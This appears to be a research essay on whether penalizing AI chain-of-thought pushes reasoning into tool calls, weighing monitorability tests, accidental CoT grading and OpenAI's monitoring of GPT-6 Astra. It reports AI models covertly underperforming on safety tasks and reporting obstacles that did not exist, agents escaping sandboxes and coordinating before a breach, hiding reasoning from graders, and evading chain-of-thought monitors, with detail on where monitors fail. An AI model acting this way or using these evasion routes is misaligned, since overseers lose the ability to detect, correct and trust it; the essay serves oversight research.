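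### Thoughts sent to a shell

The clearest report is one sentence by the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026). He writes in *What Is Reasoning* that older models with thinking switched off have reasoned in shell commands and sent the text to /dev/null, which discards whatever it receives.

The school's agent might do this by running a command that prints "low water 11.40, bus leaves 14.00, so the 12th works" to /dev/null. The computer discards the output, but the command stays in the model's context, so the model can still use it when it writes its answer. Unlike a search engine or a journey planner, the shell gives the model no new information here, only a place to write its reasoning.

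Ronacher explains that where a model reasons is a convention it learns in training. The model writes a marker that opens a thinking section, and software sends the text that follows to a separate stream. Some programs switch thinking off by starting the response with the marker that closes this section. The model then begins with its answer, but it may still tend to reason before it acts.

Ronacher names no model, shows no transcript and doesn't say how often this happened. The claim is plausible, but nobody else can check it. He attributes the behavior to the disabled thinking section, not to a penalty.

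He also mentions that a custom thinking tool can elicit reasoning from a model only when its normal reasoning is off. If that is right, it counts against displacement, because a penalized agent still has its thinking section and can fill it with harmless or reworded text. An agent that reasons in commands only when it has nowhere else to reason might never do so during training, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can't strengthen a behaviour that almost never occurs.

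Some agents already have a tool made solely for reasoning, such as the "think" tool that Anthropic offers for Claude. Claude can call it partway through a response to consider whether it has all the information it needs, for instance after reading the result of an earlier call. Anthropic describes this reasoning as less comprehensive than Claude's extended thinking, which comes before the response. If a developer penalized only the extended thinking of an agent with this tool, the agent would already have another place to reason.

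*Claude Code System Prompt for v2.0.14*, an unofficial copy of the instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, contains a rule against using shell commands or code comments to communicate with the user. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) has remarked that such prompts often read like a list of things a model used to do, so the rule may be a hint that Claude once wrote messages to users in its commands. But a message to a user isn't reasoning, and Anthropic may have added the rule as a precaution.

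### Comments and extra turns

A developer testing software that connects to Anthropic's models recorded one reasoning in code comments. The model had to check digital signatures on some data. In the comments of a Python tool call, it considered whether it had to convert a field into another format, looked at the field again, wrote "Wait", and worked out what the checking function expected. While ordinary comments explain code to a later reader, these show the model changing its mind about a question that affected the code it had to write.

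In the developer's other trace, the model set out part of its analysis in ordinary text after the thinking section, even though that section was working. Su and colleagues' models could reason about as well in comments as in a normal chain of thought, but they used comments only because a prompt told them to.

But this is poor evidence. The developer didn't name the model and suspected that the interface might have mislabelled the text. The forum that received the write-up automatically rejected it for relying on a language model. The traces may still be genuine, but nothing in them connects the comments to a penalty.

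Judging from its test scores, Claude Opus 4.5 may also have moved some of its reasoning out of its thinking. Its score on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, was the same whatever its thinking budget, but its score on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, varied with the budget. The evaluators had given it many turns on FrontierMath but only one on OTIS Mock AIME, and they suggested that it used the extra turns to make up for a smaller thinking budget.

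A model given many turns can write its reasoning in code, in comments or in plain text between calls, and the scores don't show which it used. The two sets of problems also differ in difficulty, so the number of turns may not explain the result at all. Giving the model the same problems with one turn and with many would settle whether it does, and reading the transcripts would show where the model wrote its reasoning.

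A deliberate penalty is unlikely to be the cause. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 system card, which describes its tests of the model, to clarify that it had continued to avoid training on the chain of thought. Anthropic has trained on the chain of thought by accident, but the incidents that Redwood Research lists involve other models.

### The accidental grading at OpenAI

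OpenAI's accidental grading is a better place to look for an effect of training, because the graders saw the chains of thought. OpenAI built a system to detect such grading and found the problem by running it on past training runs. It disclosed the problem in May 2026.

OpenAI checked the graders and tracked the monitorability score of GPT-5.4 Instant, one of the affected models. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI also repeated that model's training and found no effect on the score. OpenAI didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

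If the repeat left out the faulty grading, OpenAI has two versions of Instant that differ mainly in whether graders saw the reasoning. It could largely test for displacement by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing their tool calls. Redwood doesn't mention such a comparison in its review. With only one training run for each version, a small difference could be due to chance.

The comparison would be hardest for rare topics, such as the power-seeking goals in the Redwood reviewer's example. With 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories graded and 0.1 per cent of those mentioning such goals, the penalty affects 0.015 × 0.001 of all trajectories, or 15 in a million. The reviewer writes 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high and appears to be a mistake.

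The reviewer argues that even this may exceed the training in most published experiments. That argument still holds after the correction, but by a smaller margin. The reviewer guesses that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens, so 15 in a million would be 150 million tokens. A small experiment with 200 training steps, 256 attempts per step and 1,000 tokens per attempt uses about 51 million.

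OpenAI's check on the graders is also too coarse to rule out a weak effect. Two graders without access to the reasoning might disagree 3 per cent of the time just because their prompts differ slightly, so the check could miss an extra 1 per cent of disagreement caused by the reasoning. The reviewer suggests instead measuring the average difference in score between graders with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward.

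If a model did stop mentioning such goals, its chain of thought would provide less evidence about them, but the reviewer thinks it would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. The model has no particular reason to move those remarks into a tool call, since it can complete its task without them. Baker and colleagues' penalized coding agent likewise just stopped announcing its cheats. Displacement is more plausible for rare work that the task requires, such as looking up a dangerous fact, but an average over all topics could miss that too.

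### The accidental grading at Anthropic

In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic disclosed its largest error, which affected Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already affected less than 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of the older Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid this.

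A reader of Redwood's post quotes Anthropic as saying that the error affected only three areas: computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics environments. An agent that operates a computer does almost everything through tool calls, so the error put pressure on reasoning where an agent has the most opportunity to do its work in tool calls instead.

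It also allows a comparison within one model. If the grading pushed work into tool calls, Mythos should show more reasoning in its calls during computer use than during programming, which the error doesn't seem to have affected. The two tasks differ in other ways, so one would have to check whether the gap is larger than in an unaffected model. The same reader wondered whether Mythos might control its reasoning better in some of these areas than in others. Redwood's post doesn't analyse tool calls in computer use or programming.

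Redwood argues that reading 100 random samples of what the reward function received would probably have exposed the larger error. If 8 per cent of samples are faulty, the chance that 100 samples include no faulty ones is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. For the smaller error, 100 samples would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of including a faulty one. A developer can also change only the chain of thought in a stored trajectory and check whether the reward changes. A program could run this test on a large scale.

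Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models write down considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because training in effect discourages it, but he doubts that these accidents are the main source of that pressure. He thinks it comes mainly from rewards for good output, which can also shape the thinking because Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its thinking section and its output and sometimes thinks in the output. This is the feedback spillover that Drori and colleagues describe.

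If Greenblatt is right, some reasoning in these models already happens outside the thinking section. However, this would not be displacement, because the blurred boundary between thinking and output allows the training pressure to have its effect, rather than resulting from it. He is also describing ordinary output, not tool calls.

Researchers did find reasoning that Mythos hadn't written down, but it was inside the network. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal activity, indicated that in about 29 per cent of transcripts Mythos suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a training episode in which the model reasoned internally about hiding its actions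 from the grader but wrote none of this in its scratchpad.

Both findings fit models reasoning silently better than models moving their reasoning into tool calls. But a tool that examines activations can only find reasoning in activations, and it's unclear from the accounts whether anyone also searched the commands and queries. A model can easily suspect that a task is a test without writing anything, because the thought is short, so such a suspicion is weak evidence of where a long calculation would happen.

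### What changed in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the most detailed figures for a current model, comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran Guan and colleagues' tests with one monitor that read only the model's chain of thought, one that read only its actions, and one that read both.

The score multiplies the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches by the share of innocent attempts it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of misbehaviour and clears 80 per cent of innocent attempts scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

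With the CoT-only monitor, Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning. With the action-only monitor, it scored higher. At first sight this is just what displacement would produce, with less information in the reasoning and more in the actions. But displacement and silent work should differ on two other measures:

| | CoT-only monitor | Action-only monitor | Full-context monitor | Ability with reasoning off |
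|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if work moves into readable tool calls | Lower | Higher | About the same | About the same |
| Expected if the model works silently | Lower | About the same | Lower | Higher |
| Astra compared with Sol | Lower | Higher | Lower | Much higher |

Astra's results match silent work rather than reasoning inside tool calls on both measures that distinguish them. The higher action-only score still needs an explanation, and OpenAI examined the individual tests behind it.

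None of its explanations involves reasoning in tool calls. In two tests, OpenAI had changed the question, for instance by adding a patient's opinion to a health query, and Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence of the change more often than Sol's did. In another, both models secretly put confidential figures into a document, but Astra hid them more conspicuously. In two more, the difference came mainly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

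The health queries that included a patient's opinion showed something close to displacement. Even when Astra reasoned at length, it tended to give a rationale that looked independent of the opinion, so the CoT-only monitor missed the opinion's influence. Yet Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, so some of the information missing from the reasoning appeared in the answer. This didn't require a tool, and OpenAI knows of no significant penalty on the reasoning that could have caused it.

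Shorter chains of thought explain most of the fall in the CoT-only score. Astra often left out the evidence a monitor would need, and it more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length. Rewording also contributed slightly. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol was more likely to call it a way around the rule.

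### More control and more silent ability

Astra can also shape its reasoning on request far better than earlier models. OpenAI measured this with a test by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction about its reasoning 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In the UK AI Security Institute's own test, the rates were 93 per cent for Astra and 48 per cent for Sol, but control was much weaker over long reasoning.

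In one example, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about anything else. The two older models discussed the instruction and then the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the correct answer. Astra behaved like the silent agent in the school trip example, which writes about sandwiches and still gets the date right.

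Models seemed to control their outputs much better than their reasoning, which was one reason to expect work to move into queries. As that gap narrows, an agent under pressure has less need to move work there, because it can more easily keep its hazardous reasoning out of the chain of thought without changing its tool calls, at least when the task needs little written work.

OpenAI also tested Astra with its reasoning switched off and found that it could do many more tasks than earlier models. Some of these tasks, such as giving a number immediately, leave no room to reason elsewhere, so the extra ability on them can't come from reasoning hidden in a tool call or in the answer.

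The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra has a 50 per cent success rate on mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes. For Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra may have been trained on some of the problems, which would inflate its figure. The institute also didn't complete any tests of monitorability with agents, so its results can't show what Astra does when it has tools.

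In adversarial tests, OpenAI told Astra about a monitor or asked it to evade one. Astra evaded monitors that read only the chain of thought more often than Sol did, and some runs contained tool calls but no written reasoning.

### Why Astra might write less

A monitor's penalty is one possible cause, but OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't grade the chain of thought to any significant extent, though outsiders can't verify this. Inheritance from earlier models is another possibility, since Redwood notes that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of previous ones. But GPT-5.5 Thinking came after GPT-5.4, which was accidentally graded, and had very little control over its reasoning, so simple inheritance doesn't fit well.

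Much of the public alarm concerned Astra's architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that part of the model uses recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, and that safety experts feared this would let it do more of its reasoning without writing it down. A looped transformer passes information through some of the same layers several times before writing the next token.

Sheffield and colleagues' formula for opaque serial depth gives a rough idea of the effect, since this depth grows in proportion to the number of layers. The 60-layer model in the earlier example had a depth of 5,160. If 20 of its layers ran three times each, information would pass through the equivalent of 100 layers, and the depth would rise to 8,600. These numbers are invented and don't describe Astra.

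*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that the effect is limited, because the hidden state doesn't build up indefinitely over a whole trajectory and extra loops must stop helping at some point. It also says OpenAI probably restricted the number of loops to keep Astra's serial depth close to that of existing models. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that looping doesn't itself suppress the visible chain of thought. It may reduce the number of tokens a model needs, but so would making the model larger.

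OpenAI is also quite confident that the architecture didn't cause the increase in control. It observed that Astra's control over its reasoning grew markedly during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. The architecture doesn't change during that training, so something in the training must have contributed, even if the architecture made it easier. OpenAI found that the increase went along with the greater ability to work without written reasoning, but it is still investigating the cause.

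Feedback spillover remains a possible explanation. OpenAI's confidence covers only direct grading of the chain of thought, and it does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in training. As in Drori and colleagues' experiments, such penalties could make the reasoning before a penalized action less candid, even if no grader reads that reasoning. But because the penalties apply to the actions themselves, they would also discourage an agent from moving prohibited work into its tool calls.

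Astra's ability to work silently also changes the reward calculation for displacement. In the invented example with four ways of working, search earned an average of 0.70 after penalties for tool use and occasional flags. Silent work has no tool-use penalty and gives a CoT monitor nothing to flag, so it would earn more than search on any task where it succeeds more than 70 per cent of the time. If the institute's estimate carries over to other kinds of work, Astra would reach that success rate on tasks that take a person somewhat less than 31 minutes, and Sol on tasks that take somewhat less than 4 minutes. On a task that takes a person a full day, silent work would usually fail, but a search or a script could still earn reward.

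## If the work moved into tool calls, would a monitor see less of it?

A monitor that reads only the chain of thought would miss any work that moved into tool calls. It is less clear whether a monitor that reads the whole trajectory would miss it, because that monitor would also read the queries, retrieved pages and scripts.

### Why it might lose nothing

Skaf and colleagues' model could use arbitrary letters for the two sides of a coin because nobody else had to understand them. An agent using a search engine has less freedom. If the school's agent searches for "green Fridays", it gets pages about recycling. It can use synonyms, but only those that the search engine can match to the right pages, and a monitor that is itself a language model will probably understand them. The search returns ordinary text written for people to read.

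A search also leaves traces outside the trajectory, such as the search company's logs, and a developer can block a suspicious query before it runs. Neither is possible with a calculation inside the network, so if penalized work has to move out of the written reasoning, overseers should prefer that it move into searches.

If the work moved into tool calls, people outside the AI company might even see more of it. They usually get a summary of the reasoning instead of the raw text. OpenAI reports that up to 80 per cent of these summaries were missing when the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on long simulated cyber tasks. A customer whose own software runs the agent's tools still has a record of every call.

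### Why it might lose a lot

A reader can see from a query what the agent looked for, but often not why. Someone who looks up which cleaning products are dangerous to mix may be trying to avoid making a toxic gas or to make one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million agents send this query in the same words and 1,000 of them have a bad purpose. A monitor that reads only the query has to flag 999 innocent agents for every bad one. If the monitor also reads the reasoning, it can flag the half of the bad agents that write down their purpose, and suppose it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the innocent ones. It then flags 500 bad agents and 999 innocent ones, so a flagged agent has a 33 per cent chance of having a bad purpose, compared with 0.1 per cent when the monitor reads only the query.

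A search query works without a stated motive, so if training removes the purpose from the reasoning, it won't reappear in the query. Moving the work into tool calls could therefore make it visible to a monitor without revealing its purpose, which was the most useful part of the old reasoning.

An agent can also split the work into searches that each look ordinary. OpenAI's planning for Astra covers a similar danger: users might combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools into something harmful.

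How much this matters depends on the misbehaviour. OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor can recognize many highly destructive actions without seeing the agent's reasoning. An agent that deliberately does badly on a test is much harder to recognize, because its actions look like honest mistakes.

### Forty missed cheats or five

Baker and colleagues measured how much seeing the reasoning helps a monitor in the first half of their paper, before they trained any agent against one. They watched OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, from the same family as o1 and o3-mini, while it trained on coding tasks. The model had found two ways to cheat that worked on nearly every task. It could end the program before all the tests had run, or raise an error that made the testing software skip them.

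GPT-4o served as both the action monitor and the CoT monitor, with the same prompt. The only difference was that the CoT monitor also read the reasoning.

| | Caught: ending early | Caught: skipping tests | Caught: both together | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action monitor | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| CoT monitor | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Precision is the share of flags that were correct. For every 100 of these cheats, the action monitor raised about 14 other flags and the CoT monitor about 28. Some of those other flags were probably correct, because the monitors looked for any misbehaviour while the researchers counted only these two cheats.

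The researchers found the true cases afterwards with a simple text search for the telltale commands. The action monitor had the code containing those commands, but still missed 40 of every 100 cheats, compared with 5 for the CoT monitor. A full record of tool calls therefore doesn't guarantee that a monitor will detect cheating in them.

The model dates from early 2025, and nobody had penalized its reasoning, so these figures don't measure displacement, but they do suggest a rough range. If a penalized agent kept its plans out of everything it wrote, a monitor that read the whole trajectory would have little more evidence than the action monitor, which caught 60 per cent. If the agent moved its plans into queries and code comments in plain language, the monitor might do almost as well as before. Misleading comments could lower the figure below 60 per cent, and a stronger monitor than GPT-4o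 could raise it.

### A wider set of tests

Two coding cheats are a narrow basis, and Guan and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability* covers much more. OpenAI describes 13 evaluations with 24 environments, some of which include tools. They are of three kinds:

- An intervention test changes something in the agent's task and asks whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. For the school trip, the researchers might add that the head teacher prefers 5 June.
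- A process test uses a problem with only a few valid solutions, which experts have listed. The monitor has to identify the steps the agent took.
- An outcome-property test asks the monitor to predict something that the researchers can check in the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task.

Guan and colleagues use a score they call g-mean², which multiplies the share of true cases the monitor flags by the share of other cases it clears. OpenAI later reported the same score for Astra. If an agent cheats in 1 per cent of its attempts, a monitor that never raises a flag is right 99 per cent of the time, but its g-mean² is zero. Baker and colleagues' results can't be converted into this score, because precision also depends on how often the agent cheats.

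Intervention tests need a change that affects the agent, or the monitor has nothing to detect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses the same score, excludes cases where the change altered the output in fewer than 5 per cent of instances.

In almost every setting, monitoring the chain of thought worked substantially better than monitoring actions and outputs. When monitors of o4-mini, another OpenAI model, reasoned for longer, their scores rose faster if they had access to the chain of thought. This suggests that the actions contained less of the information the monitors needed, in which case a more capable monitor wouldn't close the whole gap.

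However, the size of that gap depends on which tests are used. Intervention tests are about why an answer changed, which an agent's actions seldom reveal. If most of the tests involved destructive actions, the gap would probably be smaller.

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that access to an agent's chain of thought improved detection when the agent revealed a secret side task there and its tool calls contained no evidence of it. Displacement would put some of that evidence into the tool calls, so reading the reasoning should help less. The paper's main tests leave out the chain of thought because a monitor can't count on it being available or truthful.

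In September 2026, OpenAI repeated Guan and colleagues' tests for Astra, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger monitor than GPT-4o. Monitors that could read the reasoning again did substantially better than the action-only monitor, even though the action-only monitor also received the results of tool calls. In his November blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as finding that the next version is better at evading CoT monitoring in some tests. He adds that monitors with both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular sabotage or escape attempts.

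Guan and colleagues published part of the suite, so outsiders can run that part. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) used it to compare two open models. The public part has only one outcome-property dataset, and DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it, so a monitor had no misbehavior to detect. OpenAI expects this problem to grow as models behave better in tests.

None of these comparisons used agents that had moved penalized work into tool calls. An experimenter could measure the loss directly by giving the trajectories from the proposed test with tidal islands to a CoT-only monitor, an action-only monitor and a full-trajectory monitor.

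### Who else has to understand the text?

Tools differ in how much a reader can learn from them. A useful way to compare them is by who, apart from the agent, has to understand what the agent writes.

| Tool | Who has to understand the text | What a reader can learn | What may stay unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search query | A search engine | The topic, and sometimes the whole question | The purpose |
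| Retrieved page | Its original readers | Everything the agent could have learned from it | Which part the agent used |
| Code execution | A computer | The exact calculation | What the numbers stand for |
| Stored notes | Only the agent | Potentially as much as from a chain of thought | Anything the agent writes in a private code |

Search queries are the easiest tool calls for a monitor to read, but short ones reveal less than long ones. "Tide times June" could come from an angler, while "Which Fridays in June can you walk to the island between 9.30 and 14.00" reveals almost the whole problem.

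A retrieved page is also plain text, but there is much more of it. If an agent opens 20 pages of 5,000 tokens each, the monitor has to read 100,000 tokens, even though the agent may have used only one line. The monitor also needs the page as the agent received it, not just the web address, because the page may change.

Code runs the same whether a variable is called "low_water" or "x7". The school's agent could run a script that takes four numbers, adds and subtracts three from each, and prints "12". A monitor can run the script again and get the same result, which nobody can do with a thought. But the monitor has to work out that the numbers are times of low water, which is easy if the agent copied them from a tide table earlier in the trajectory but may not be if it typed them from memory.

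Stored notes offer the least protection against private codes. An agent that writes "the 12th is green" to a file can read it back an hour later without anyone else knowing what "green" means. Skaf and colleagues' small models had trouble inventing such codes, so agents are more likely to write plain notes at first, which would be as useful to a monitor as ordinary reasoning. Notes can also pass from one session or agent to another, so a monitor that reads one trajectory at a time may miss the connection. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board they had improvised in software for distributing code packages. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on those evaluations.

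### What each remedy costs

A developer could remove the direct push towards tool calls by keeping judgements about the reasoning out of the reward. It would then accept a slightly weaker model or a higher computing bill so that it can still monitor the model, a trade-off that Baker and colleagues call a monitorability tax. For example, Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power and may take longer to answer. The developer also can't train the raw reasoning to comply with its usage policies, so it may have to show users a summary written by another model.

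Under this policy, penalties on outputs can still spill over into the reasoning, though Drori and colleagues' remedies reduce this. Developers can also grade reasoning by accident, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have done. And the developer gives up the early improvement that Baker and colleagues saw when they trained against a monitor, before the agent learned to hide its cheating.

Reading whole trajectories without training the model on the monitor's verdict fits well with that policy, but it takes computing power and people's time. When OpenAI had Astra repeat 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding sessions, monitors gave low-severity flags to about 7,400 of them (13.62 per cent) and more serious flags to only 34. People can review 34 cases carefully, but hazardous work moved into ordinary-looking searches would more likely be among the 7,400 or go unflagged.

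Even then, the monitor's verdict can influence training indirectly. Baker and colleagues used their monitor to find flaws in the coding tasks and then fixed them. This removes the cheats that the monitor can find and leaves the others for the agent to learn. They had seen no evidence that this made cheating harder to detect, but they thought it might push very slightly in that direction.

A monitor can also learn a missing purpose by asking the agent, for example, why it looked up the tides. Guan and colleagues found that asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy", improved monitorability, especially after short reasoning. But the improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the answer and not the new chain of thought behind it, so this method too works best with a model that still reasons candidly. OpenAI describes the results as preliminary.

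Extending the penalty to queries is more tempting because it discourages displacement directly. In the invented example with four ways of working, search lost its advantage once the monitor flagged 30 per cent of searches. The penalty would also change the queries themselves, as it did for Yang and colleagues' agents. In their case the new queries were safer, as intended.

An agent that still needed the tide times might instead search for "visitor information" and find them at the bottom of the page. The monitor would see vague reasoning and a vague query, and only the page would contain a clue. The agent would also have more incentive to use code, notes and silent work. Innocent agents use the same queries, so some would lose reward for ordinary research and might learn to search too little.

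Penalizing a query makes sense when the query is itself the harm, such as a search for instructions for making a dangerous chemical. If the agent is planning to cheat, its searches are mainly evidence of the plan, and a penalty teaches it to leave less evidence. In either case, the developer should keep a separate monitor that never affects the reward, to check whether the agent has learned to satisfy the monitor it is trained against.

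### What OpenAI chose for Astra

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced that it would monitor all external use of the model that involves tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this has a "significant compute cost". The company considers the model's own alignment the main protection, and wants monitoring to make misbehaviour visible and add another layer of defence. The monitor reads both the chain of thought and the actions in real time and intervenes in severe cases, so it would still cover work that moved from Astra's reasoning into its tool calls.

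OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring its frontier models in most settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. The company had also decided to train these models without live internet access. An agent in training can then search only what the company provides, which should make it easier to keep a copy of every page.

To limit the cost, the system examines some traffic more closely than the rest. Small classifiers first screen the model's activations, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. A language model then reviews the reasoning and tool use in whatever the classifiers flag, plus a random 5 per cent of the rest. Employees' coding sessions and training runs of the most advanced models go straight to this review. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent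 reconstructs the full sequence of events.

Suppose that the classifiers miss a displaced search and the reviewer would recognize 60 per cent of such searches. The system then has a 3 per cent chance of catching any given one. If an agent runs 100 of them, the chance of catching at least one is about 95 per cent, provided that the reviewer's mistakes are independent. They may not be, because Wong and colleagues found that real monitors make patterned mistakes, so a reviewer that misreads one kind of query may misread it every time. The investigating agent could piece together ten harmless-looking searches, but only after the reviewer has flagged something.

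OpenAI has tested the system on its record of the Hugging Face incident. In the test, the monitors raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, and no independent check has been published. In a real case in September, a model reached the internet through a loophole. The monitors detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later.

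An escape from a sealed environment is suspicious whatever the reason for it, but the monitors did worse when the actions looked ordinary. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's account of Astra adding needless steps, abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

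OpenAI's researchers noticed the pattern themselves, then gave Astra matched coding tasks that the prompt described either as safety research or as work to improve capabilities. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the hidden requirements under the safety description and about 16 per cent under the capabilities description. The researcher Marcus Williams says there is no evidence that Astra did this strategically, and that it may have found the tasks dubious without wanting to refuse them.
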